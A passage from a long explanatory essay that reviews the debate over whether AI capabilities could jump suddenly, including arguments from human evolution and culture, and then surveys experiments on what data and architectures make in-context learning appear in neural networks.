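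However, AlphaZero learned from games with clear results, whereas Byrnes's learner would have to judge its own ideas in subjects without them. Nobody knows how to build the part that would do this judging, so AlphaZero is weak evidence of how quickly researchers could improve it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that even a simple core could take a long time to turn into working algorithms. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes maintained that language models have improved through a long series of steps, to the extent that they have, largely because they depend on data and computing power, and that a brain-like system would not share this dependence.

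### The argument from human evolution

The case for a sudden, general jump relies on four premises.

1. A small genetic change separates humans from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees.
2. With the resulting brain, people mastered domains for which natural selection had never prepared them.
3. This happened suddenly by evolutionary standards.
4. Training an AI system is enough like evolution for the same thing to happen again.

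Biologists broadly accept that the genetic change was small, and Byrnes infers from this that evolution did not have to add separate abilities for farming, science and computing. But a small genetic change can have a large effect if, for example, it makes the same brain tissue grow for longer. Pope thinks our ancestors' individual abilities increased smoothly as their brains became larger or more efficient. If so, the genetic evidence is consistent with gradual improvement in an existing way of learning and does not require a new one.

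### Who or what mastered the new domains

Soares points out that people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He infers that the human brain's abilities generalised far beyond the problems that shaped it. Critics object that no single brain achieved this alone. Rocket engineers relied on centuries of mathematics, metalwork and chemistry that other people had worked out.

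The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about this in a long exchange of essays in 2008, and they debated it again in person in 2011. Hanson held that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, meaning the knowledge and skills it has accumulated, and much less from its architecture, the general design by which it thinks. He thought content was made up of a huge number of pieces, most of them useful mainly in their own subject. A new AI system with a better architecture would therefore still have to acquire the content of each domain, and would get most of it from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky gave architecture much more weight.

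The timing of human progress gives Hanson's side some support. *AGI Ruin* puts the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year burst of human development, and Byrnes notes that people had roughly our intelligence 100,000 years ago. For most of that time they had no farming, so a modern brain was not enough to produce it. But chimpanzees have had just as long and have accumulated nothing comparable, so the brain must have mattered too.

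Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives the most detailed account of how both could be true. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass information to the next generation. Humans also pass on part of what they learn through language and teaching, so each generation starts with better training data than the last. This made progress much faster without a sudden improvement in how individual brains learned.

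Pope estimates the size of the effect. If a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes

$$2 \times 20 \times 31{,}500{,}000 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning reaches the next generation, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. An update to a brain and a change in a species' genes are not really the same unit, so the figure is very rough. But the fraction that survives could be a hundred times smaller and culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast.

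Other animals also pass some things on outside their genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers can inherit a dam. But only humans have benefited this much from culture, probably because other animals pass on about the same amount in every generation, which gives their young a fixed head start. Progress speeds up only if the amount passed on keeps growing.

Byrnes argues that Pope leaves out what makes human knowledge grow. Passing on ideas is not enough, because people also have to recognise which ones are good and build on them, and they do this in every field. He adds that human knowledge is still growing rapidly, long after culture began. This is a good reply to the claim that culture explains everything, since culture seems to depend on general judgement. But it doesn't show that this judgement appeared suddenly. People may have improved it gradually in each field through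 practice.

### Why the jump was sudden

Soares's evidence for suddenness includes records such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Animals improved these records slowly over millions of years, and then humans with machines far exceeded them in a very short time.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that the rise of humans was abrupt but explains it by what evolution was selecting for. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that evolution changes gradually on the narrow measure it optimises, reproductive fitness, but can change very quickly on other measures, such as dominating the world. For example, birds' flight improved gradually under natural selection for flying well, while human airspeed jumped even though natural selection never favoured humans for flying fast.

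AI developers, by contrast, will work on making their systems useful from the start. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve much more steadily than it did in our ancestors. He predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, so he calls this a slow takeoff only by comparison with the faster alternative.

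*Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether some simple change to chimpanzees, such as a stronger tendency to copy others exactly, would make them much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution might not have produced it, because an animal gains little from copying companions that know little worth copying. Engineers who wanted useful chimpanzees would look for such a change and probably find it early. An AI system with the same weakness would then improve in steps as developers removed each obstacle.

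This reply works best if every step towards general learning ability makes a system somewhat more useful. If several parts are useless until they are all in place, developers have no small improvements to guide them. Byrnes thinks this would be true of a learner that doesn't imitate people, because it would have to nearly reach human level before it did anything language models couldn't already do.

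Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable invention for years, but gives wheels on suitcases as an exception. An idea can also be simple but hard to find, as many mathematical proofs have been. He then asks supporters of gradual progress what bottleneck would keep a system impressive but well short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. Christiano's argument doesn't identify one, but Byrnes can't yet show that there isn't one, because the system doesn't exist.

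### Whether AI training resembles evolution

As Patel pointed out to Chollet, evolution can be seen as the outer loop behind human learning. Pope accepts this but argues that the inner loop made updates far more often, with each human brain performing over a billion for every one that evolution made. Almost all of that learning was then lost, so an enormous unused resource became available as soon as people could pass some of it on. AI developers don't waste computation in this way, because they put most of it into training one large model and keep the result.

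They do usually train each new model from scratch, which also throws learning away. But each leading model uses much more computation than the one before. If it uses ten times as much, then all the earlier models together used only

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1{,}000} + \dots = \frac{1}{9}$$

as much as the newest one. Saving everything those models had learned would add about 11%, which is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold change in Pope's estimate for humans.

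Pope concludes that we can infer nothing from evolution about how quickly AI will advance. He compares evolution to a car manufacturer whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing about their own cars from those explosions.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard is too strict. He argues that discarding every historical case whose cause we understand and which doesn't apply directly to AI would rule out most comparisons of this kind. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky anticipates a reply like Pope's and complains that such critics give great weight to cases where no general intelligence emerged and little to the only case where an outer loop produced one.

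That single case shows that general intelligence is possible, as Clune also argued. It is much weaker evidence that general intelligence will arrive suddenly in AI, because the suddenness may have come from a feature of evolution that AI training lacks. Mowshowitz is right that Pope's explanation doesn't make the comparison worthless, but if the explanation is correct, the comparison should count for much less.

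Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training. He prefers to compare training to what a person learns in a lifetime, and the code that engineers write to the genome. His version of the view therefore does not need the fourth premise. It requires only that one brain design can learn many domains and that researchers eventually work out how it does so. The suddenness of the change would then depend on how quickly researchers improve the algorithm after discovering it. Byrnes's best guess is that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run.

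Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress either. AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people do. But he expects the gains to be less general than a sharp left turn would require. He argues that human abilities became broad because people kept extending their "training data" to new subjects, especially through science. A system that ran a million biology experiments would become much better at biology, but Pope sees no reason to expect it to improve at economics.

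### What each side expects of trained learners

Suppose researchers repeatedly test a network during its training to measure how many examples it needs to learn new chess endings, new facts about proteins, and the grammar of an invented language unlike anything in its training data. At first it needs 1,000, 4,000 and 2,000 examples, respectively.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, all three numbers should at some point fall sharply together, perhaps to 100, 400 and 200, without a change in the mix of training data. Hanson and Pope would expect the numbers to fall separately. More text about proteins would reduce the 4,000 but have little effect on the other two, and the invented grammar would improve least because nothing in training covers it. Christiano's argument is about how abrupt the change is, so he could accept that all three numbers fall together if they fall gradually.

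Ordinary progress in AI doesn't help much in deciding between these predictions. Developers usually add data on many subjects and enlarge the network at the same time, so scores in unrelated fields rise together whether or not the fields share a method of learning. The invented grammar is the most informative part of the test because better coverage in the training data can't explain an improvement there.

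Byrnes expects no such jump in language models, however large they become, so its absence there would count against Yudkowsky and Soares but not against him. He expects it from a different kind of system that may not exist yet. He does predict that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, so a language model that did this would prove him wrong.

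Soares admits that his prediction is hard to test in advance, and that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify the levels and only hopes he would recognise them.

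## Whether the data or the architecture makes in-context learning appear

Researchers first noticed in-context learning in language models at about the time transformers replaced recurrent networks, so the new architecture could have been responsible, but so could the training text. In 2022 Chan and colleagues varied the two separately, using networks small enough to train many times, and concluded that both were necessary. Later experiments have weakened the conclusion about architecture and changed researchers' view of which properties of the data matter.

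### A task with two solutions

The networks had to label an Omniglot character after seeing eight labelled examples, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore succeed either by memorising each character's label or by finding the same character among the eight examples and copying its label.

Copying a label works only if the character is among the examples. In some sequences it appeared there three times, as did a second character, so that the network could not simply give the most common label. The researchers called these sequences bursty. A bursty item appears several times close together and then not for a long while, as a person's name does in a news archive. In the other sequences the researchers picked the characters at random, so the network usually had to rely on memory.

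Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences were better at using examples to label characters they had not seen in training, but worse at recalling the labels of familiar characters without examples. In some runs, the ability to use examples faded as training continued.

The researchers then kept 90% of the sequences bursty and varied the number of characters. In-context learning improved as the number rose from 100 to 1,600, and improved again when they rotated and mirrored the drawings to make 12,800 characters. Some characters look the same after a rotation, though, so part of the last improvement may have come from giving one shape several labels.

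In-context learning was stronger when the researchers gave each character several possible labels. For each sequence, they picked one of a character's labels at random and used it throughout. Many words similarly vary in meaning between documents but keep the same meaning within one. In-context learning also tended to be stronger when the images of a character had random noise or were drawn by 20 different people, and it was weakest when every character had a single fixed image. This surprised the researchers, because varied images also make it harder to match a character with the examples.

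### Why a rare character favours the context

Suppose a network is learning 12,800 characters and mislabels one in a bursty sequence. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly. Part of the adjustment links this character to its label, and part makes the network more likely to find a matching character in the sequence and copy the label next to it.

On average, the network processes 12,800 sequences before it has to label this character again, and the updates in between may erase the link. But about nine in ten of those sequences reward copying, whichever characters they contain. When the rare character returns in a bursty sequence, the sequence also includes three labelled examples of it, so a network that has learned to copy can label it without the link.

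If there are $N$ equally common characters and a share $b$ of the sequences is bursty, the network practises copying in a share $b$ of its sequences and any one label in a share $1/N$. Copying therefore gets

$$\frac{b}{1/N} = bN$$

times as much practice as any one label. With $b = 0.9$ this is 90 times for 100 characters, 1,440 times for 1,600 and 11,520 times for 12,800.

The calculation leaves out a second effect, which is that once copying works, the network makes few errors on bursty sequences, so they do little to train it to memorise labels. This may be why networks trained on 1,600 characters memorised labels much more slowly than those trained on fewer, even when compared after the same number of encounters with each character.

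The same reasoning applies to the other two properties. If a character has five equally likely labels, a model relying on memory can be right only one time in five, while the examples in the context show which label applies. Varied drawings make it harder both to memorise labels and to use the examples, but they evidently hurt memorisation more, because the model has to recognise a character in many people's handwriting after seeing it only rarely.

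This is a small-scale version of Gwern's argument that a general procedure takes fewer resources than memorising when there is enough to memorise, but it also requires characters to appear in bursts. Without bursts, more characters would only make the task harder, because the examples would rarely contain the answer.

### Keeping both kinds of learning

Large language models can use examples and also remember facts, whereas these networks mostly did one at the expense of the other. Chan and colleagues suspected that this was because all their characters were equally common. Words are not. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the probability of the item with rank $x$ is

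$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}.$$

An exponent $\alpha$ of 0 makes all items equally common, and a larger exponent makes the distribution more unequal. With 12,800 characters and $\alpha = 1$, the most common character accounts for about 10% of occurrences and the top ten for about 29%. The character ranked 10,000th appears about once in 100,000 occurrences.

With an exponent of $\alpha = 0$, the networks used examples but memorised nothing. With large exponents, they memorised the common characters and stopped using examples. At $\alpha = 1$, they memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. They did not memorise the rare characters at any exponent.

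Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. The match is suggestive, but the researchers warn that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions. The in-context test also considered only the two labels shown in the examples. When the networks could choose from all the labels they knew, those trained with $\alpha = 1$ often chose one that was not in the context. They still scored above chance, so they had both abilities but did not always use the right one.

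### Whether exact repetition does the work

A transformer typically copies a label using an induction head, which is a pair of attention steps. The first step adds information about each image to the label that follows it. The second compares the new image with that information, finds the best match and copies its label. Neither step is useful without the other, so learning just one does little to reduce the model's error during training.

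Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* that exact repetition gets training past this obstacle. If the examples include an identical copy of the new image, the comparison becomes trivial, so the network can learn the other step first. Ordinary text is full of exact repetition because a word looks the same each time it appears.

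They trained transformers on Omniglot and found that exact copies made in-context learning stronger and more stable. A single copy among the eight examples was enough, so the sequences did not have to be very bursty. On three collections of more complex images of everyday objects and textures, the networks learned to label new classes from examples when the sequences contained copies, but bursty sequences without copies produced no in-context learning.

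This seems to conflict with the finding that varied drawings help, but the two results could both hold if variation between sequences makes memorising harder while repetition within a sequence makes matching easier. The networks with one fixed image per character could also match images easily, but memorising was easy for them too.

Bratulić and colleagues also confirmed that networks rely more on the context when memorising is difficult. Networks trained on 200, 400 or 600 Omniglot characters did not learn in context until the researchers gave the character to be classified a wrong label in 20% of the sequences. In bursty sequences, they also gave that character the same wrong label in the examples, so the network could still find the expected answer by copying from the context but not by recalling the usual label.

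They then tried recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), which are noisy and vary a lot between people. The networks had to use labelled examples in the input to classify recordings from three datasets that were not in the training data. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Training sequences | BNCI | HGD | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 33.5% | 33.2% | 33.8% |
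| Bursty, some labels swapped | 35.2% | 34.8% | 38.8% |
| Bursty, some labels swapped, exact copies | 37.6% | 39.7% | 47.7% |

The improvement is real but small on two of the datasets. Arranging the data well did not make up for how hard the recordings are to compare.

Language models also learn tasks whose answers, unlike copied labels, don't appear in the input. For example, a model should answer "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ability also depends on repetition. They trained two language models with a billion weights each on the same text, but ignored one model's errors on every token it could have predicted by copying from an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from that model's training signal.

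The second model became much worse at copying, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Removing the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect, at least over the first 5,000 training steps. But across 34 tasks like the one with capitals, the second model averaged 19.5% with five examples, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that the correct answer did not appear among the examples, the second model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Apparently, the ordinary model had been getting some answers right by copying from the examples, and it still copied when the correct answer wasn't among them.

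So rewarding exact copying matters for learning to copy, but some other kinds of in-context learning develop with little of that reward. The experiment doesn't show that these other kinds would develop without repetition, because the repeated phrases were still in the text the model read. The tasks also rely on stored knowledge. A model that has already learned the capital of Egypt needs the examples only to identify the task as naming capitals.

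*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tries to define the relevant property more precisely by replacing burstiness with two quantities. The first is how often a context contains a pair of tokens and later repeats the pair's first token, and the second is how often the pair's second token then follows again. The paper tentatively estimates that induction heads form only when the first quantity is above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second is above one between 0.1 and 0.15.

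A single measure of burstiness can mislead. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) compares ways of assembling documents into training sequences. Two of them gave clearly different results even though their sequences were equally bursty by the paper's measure. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarises the earlier findings as showing that in-context learning takes much more training, or does not appear, without rare tokens, burstiness and variation within classes. On that reading, some of these properties may speed up in-context learning without being necessary for it.

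### Networks without attention

Chan and colleagues repeated their experiment with simple recurrent networks and LSTMs. They did 90 training runs, including transformers for comparison, with 2 or 12 layers and a range of learning rates. No recurrent network did better than chance at labelling new characters from examples. The transformers also matched or beat the recurrent networks at memorising, so the recurrent networks weren't simply better at that instead.

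The networks were only roughly equal in size, with about 831,000 weights in the 12-layer transformer and about 628,000 in the 12-layer LSTM. More importantly, recurrent networks had already learned from their input in other experiments, including Wang and colleagues' with slot machines and Rabinowitz's with curves. Every episode in those experiments had a new answer, so there was nothing to memorise. The failure on Omniglot may therefore show only that recurrent networks rarely learn the in-context solution when another one is available.

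Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, tested this with 13 architectures. Three were recurrent and two were transformers. Most of the others were newer designs, such as Mamba, that try to combine the efficient step-by-step processing of recurrent networks with the fast training of transformers. On tasks that left nothing to memorise, such as working out from "a 1 b 3 c 2 b" that 3 comes next, all 13 could learn in context, though some did much worse as the tasks became harder.

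Lee and colleagues then trained every architecture on Omniglot sequences like those of the 2022 experiment, in 1,512 runs. Without bursty sequences, none learned in context. When half the sequences were bursty, two learned in context readily: Hyena, which uses long convolutions instead of attention, and a transformer based on Llama 2. At 90%, a transformer based on GPT-2 and three of the newer designs (Mamba, H3 and RWKV) did too. The recurrent networks usually memorised, but the best run of each type learned to use the examples, which contradicts the earlier finding that they could not. Lee and colleagues put these successes down to lucky training settings.

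An architecture can be able to learn in context but unlikely to do so. RetNet was among the best architectures on the tasks with nothing to memorise, but when trained only on bursty Omniglot sequences, it learned to use the in-context examples in only 2 of 108 runs. Those two runs took more than 30,000 training steps, while the architectures that learned readily took fewer than 10,000.

One plausible reason for the difference is that attention can compare a new image directly with every example, while a recurrent network has to compress all eight examples into its memory before the new image arrives. Louis Kirsch and colleagues likewise found that the size of a network's memory mattered more for this kind of learning than its number of weights did. However, Mamba also has a fixed-size memory and did well, so attention is not the only way to solve the problem.

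Even a plain feed-forward network, which has neither attention nor memory, can learn from examples if it receives them in a single list of numbers. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, gave such networks points labelled by cluster and had them label another point. With enough computation, they did as well as transformers. As the number of clusters grew, the networks switched from memorising to using the examples, as the Omniglot networks did with more characters, but they needed somewhat more clusters than transformers did.

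A second task was to work out a linear formula from example inputs and outputs. The feed-forward networks failed to learn it at all when the input contained more than 26 examples. Transformers stayed close to the best possible accuracy, and so did MLP-Mixers, which alternate between combining information across examples and within each one. Tong and Pehlevan say it remains unclear how networks of this kind would compare with transformers on large, realistic problems.

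### DNA and video

If the statistics of the data matter more than its content, in-context learning should also appear in models trained on data other than language. Under the broader definition that Lampinen and colleagues use, training on even very simple sequences can produce it. In their simplest example, a network trained to repeat a list of numbers after a delay can also repeat lists it has never seen. This is hardly learning in the usual sense, but the network does use new information without changing any weights.

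DNA is a good test because it has only four letters and no human author. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied Evo2, an existing family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter in genomes. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another. One rule flips every digit and then sets the first four to zero, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. They replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2, and with two randomly chosen digits from 0 to 9 for Qwen3, a family of language models. The largest models in the two families took similar amounts of computation to train.

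Each model saw between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and then had to apply it to a new string. In both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same amount. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35%. The accuracy of always guessing the most common output among the examples did not improve as examples were added.

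The format was less familiar to Qwen3 than to Evo2, so these scores don't show that DNA is better training data than text. Qwen3 copied a string unchanged only 12.5% of the time, though its models do this easily in an ordinary layout. Evo2 was trained almost entirely on long sequences of the same few letters. When the researchers used actual 0s and 1s, Qwen3 did far better, presumably because its training text included exercises with binary numbers.

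The experiment shows that in-context learning does not require training on human language. Evo2 even solved tasks that can't be solved by copying an output from the examples. But the researchers did not vary Evo2's training data, so they couldn't tell which property of DNA was responsible. Genomes contain repeats and recurring motifs, and Breslow and colleagues accept that language and DNA may share the statistical features that matter. Evo2 also combines attention with convolutions, so the experiment shows that in-context learning does not require a pure transformer, but not whether a model of this size could learn in context without attention.

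Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the training data directly in *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*. They used recordings from head-mounted cameras, each with a short description such as "The camera wearer cuts a carrot". The model saw 16 clips with descriptions and had to describe a new clip. To make the data bursty, the researchers chose eight clips with the same type of action as the new one and eight with the same type of object, but none with both. No single example contained the full answer, so the model had to combine parts of several.

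More examples led to better descriptions, even for combinations of action and object that the researchers had left out of training. They then removed each property in turn by picking the example clips at random, keeping only the 100 or 500 most common combinations, or replacing varied wording with one standard word for each action and object. All three properties contributed, to different degrees.

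This extends the Omniglot findings to much more realistic data, with two qualifications. The system contained a language model already trained on text, and the researchers left its weights unchanged, so in-context learning did not have to develop from nothing. Also, cutting the training set to the 100 most common combinations reduced its variety as well as its long tail of rare items, so the experiment doesn't show which of those changes mattered.

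### Whether the right data is enough

Efficient learning depends on the architecture as well as the training data. When trained on the same Omniglot sequences, the Llama 2 design reliably learned to learn from examples, while RetNet almost never did. The architecture is an inductive bias that people chose, and it affects which of two equally correct solutions a model learns.

Architecture also matters less than the 2022 results suggested. Several designs without attention learn in context readily, and most others do so at least occasionally. But none of the 13 architectures learned in context on Omniglot without bursty sequences. When a network can memorise instead, suitable data seems closer to a requirement, while a suitable architecture makes in-context learning more likely and quicker to appear.

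A highly varied training set can also fail to produce fast learning if related items rarely occur together. The sequences without bursts came from the same large set of characters, but networks trained on them did not learn to use examples. Chan and colleagues point out that engineers often rebalance datasets to make every class equally common, which removes the rare items that encourage in-context learning.

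Basic in-context learning also does not require a large model. The Omniglot transformers had fewer than a million weights, so a procedure for matching and copying evidently needs few weights.

The Omniglot experiments also required only matching and copying. The networks labelled characters they had never seen, so they were not just recalling training examples. But even 12,800 characters provide only variations on a single kind of task, which one procedure solves every time. Supporters of the acquired-skill view can accept every Omniglot result and say that the networks had acquired one useful skill.

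## Whether trained models learn new tasks or identify tasks they have seen

A model that does better with more examples may be learning a new task, or it may only be identifying a task it learned during training, which is called task identification. The coin learner trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 improved with each toss, but it was only working out which of the two coins it had. Similarly, a language model that translates well after reading ten translated sentences may have learned to translate during training and may need the examples only to recognize that it should translate. Learning a new task and identifying a familiar one both produce a rising learning curve, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

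### Identifying the kind of document

Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model learns in context by identifying a kind of text it saw in training. Most documents keep to one subject and format. A short biography, for example, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and the paper calls this hidden kind a concept. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, the model infers that it is reading biographical facts and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

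Like the coin learner, the model weights each concept by how well that concept explains the text so far. But prompts don't look like training text. After "German", a real biography would continue with Einstein's occupation, not another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still identify the right concept. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of about $e^{nr}$, where $r$ is the average evidence per example. If $r$ is −0.5, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight to less than 1% of its starting value. For $r$ to be negative, each example has to supply more information about the concept than the unnatural jump between examples removes. Longer examples therefore help, and so do the inputs by themselves, since a list of famous names suggests biography even without the nationalities.

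The proof assumes that the right concept was in the training data. To see what happens when it wasn't, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts, each with its own probabilities for what follows what. Transformers and LSTMs trained on this text were more accurate when prompts contained more and longer examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the LSTM reached 96% accuracy and the best transformer 85%, perhaps because an LSTM works more like the process that generated the text. But when the prompts came from five new concepts, a transformer failed to learn them from the examples.

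This is what we would expect if trained models identify tasks they have seen, but five concepts are very few. A transformer trained on thousands of tasks might behave differently, as the coin learner trained on all biases did.

### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a list $w$ of eight numbers. An input $x$ was also a list of eight numbers, and the output was

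$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise},$$

where the noise had a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.25. A transformer read a sequence of up to 16 input–output pairs from one task and predicted each output from the pairs before it. The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random from a bell-shaped distribution and used only those for training. Task diversity here means this number of different tasks. They then tested the transformer on new tasks from the same bell-shaped distribution.

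They compared it with two ideal predictors. The first knows the $M$ training tasks and nothing else. It estimates $w$ as an average of the trained tasks $w_i$, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right).$$

The second is ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a formula to data that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

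$$\hat{w} = (X^{T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{T} y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ contains the outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best predictor if any task from the bell-shaped distribution may come up.

A one-dimensional case shows how differently they behave. Suppose the training tasks were $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the true $w$ is 0.5, and every example has $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The squared errors of the two trained tasks on one example are 0.25 and 2.25. Dividing by $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$ gives 0.5 and 4.5, so $w = 1$ fits better by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. The two tasks therefore get weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the estimate is $0.982 - 0.018 = 0.96$. Ridge regression gives $0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40$. After four examples, the factor is $e^{16}$, about nine million, so the first estimate is almost exactly 1, while ridge regression gives $2/(4 + 0.25)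 = 0.47$.

| Examples | True $w$ | Average over trained tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

On the new task, further examples only make the first predictor more confident in the wrong answer. When the true $w$ is one of the trained values (the last two rows, with $y = 1$), the same predictor reaches the right answer almost at once and beats ridge regression.

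The average over trained tasks is also the Bayesian predictor for the training data, so it has the lowest possible training loss. A perfectly trained network would compute this average and, however large $M$ was, could not learn new tasks unless they happened to be close to the trained ones.

### The network that missed its target

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like a predictor that averages over its training tasks, and it was accurate on those tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks it began to depart from that predictor, and by about 32,000 it predicted new tasks almost as well as ridge regression. It then did slightly worse on the training tasks than it could have, so its ability to learn new tasks depended on not reaching the lowest training loss.

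Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had just memorised the tasks imprecisely, so that each covered a small region around itself. They built a predictor that works this way and chose the amount of blurring that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still beat it. They also tested tasks halfway between two trained ones, like the true value of 0.5 in the example, though they rescaled these to a typical size. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did no better at the midpoint than the average over trained tasks. With 1,024, it did better than that average but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

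This result rules out the strongest form of the identification account, in which a model can only retrieve tasks from training. It gives less support to the view that the model is a general learner, because all the new tasks were linear formulas from the same distribution as the training tasks. A network that has learned something like ridge regression, which could count as a single skill, needs only eight numbers from the prompt.

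### Why more data can help or hurt

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences from 128 million to two and four times as many, drawn from the same set of tasks. With between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks (1,024 to 16,384), the extra data made the network more like the average over trained tasks and worse at new ones. Above a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression and improved it on new tasks. The threshold was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or more training steps.

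A plausible reason is that the network has two solutions available. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the choice as a competition between fitting the training data and staying simple. In their model, the log odds that a network memorises the training tasks are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - C(M).$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $C$ is how much more complex that predictor is, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data it needs. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly the network responds to evidence. When there are few tasks, memorising them improves the predictions a lot and takes little storage, so more training soon favours it. As the number of tasks grows, memorising improves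 the predictions less and takes much more storage. When there are many tasks, the network therefore stays with the simple solution, and extra training can help it carry out that solution more accurately.

With only three fitted constants for each setting, the model predicted the outputs of transformers in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from an urn. For regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. The model also implies that the threshold isn't absolute, because the first term keeps growing with $N$. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. They reject the claim that such networks only come closer to the general solution, made by Raventós and colleagues, who had trained a smaller transformer on about a billion sequences without seeing a reversal above its threshold. The drift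 may be too slow to appear in runs of that length, or it may depend on the task.

The two groups also disagree about whether to call the general solution Bayesian, though they agree on what the network does. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the tasks in the training set. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that it is optimal for the distribution those tasks came from, and that a learner biased toward simple explanations could reasonably choose it.

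### How many tasks are enough

The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for regression problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it grew about in proportion to the number of dimensions. Covering the space of tasks would take far more, since even ten possible values for each number in $w$ would give $10^8$ combinations in 8 dimensions and $10^{32}$ in 32. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the average over trained tasks fell further behind as the dimensions increased.

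Three data points are too few to establish a law. But if the pattern holds more widely, training doesn't need to include a task similar to each one that a model should be able to learn. That would weaken Chollet's argument that millions of training tasks are a negligible share of the possible ones, at least where a single procedure can solve all the tasks. Tasks in a changing world may not share such a procedure.

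Making a small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, presumably because memorising became easier. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Raventós and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to learn many tasks quite unlike their training text, but they note that nobody knows how to divide such text into tasks and count them.

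### Learning that transfers between image sets

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, looked for learning that would carry over to different kinds of data. They created tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. Multiply all the images by a random matrix, which turns each digit into what looks like noise.
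2. Shuffle the labels, so that all the 3s might become 7s.
3. Use the same matrix and the same shuffle throughout the task.

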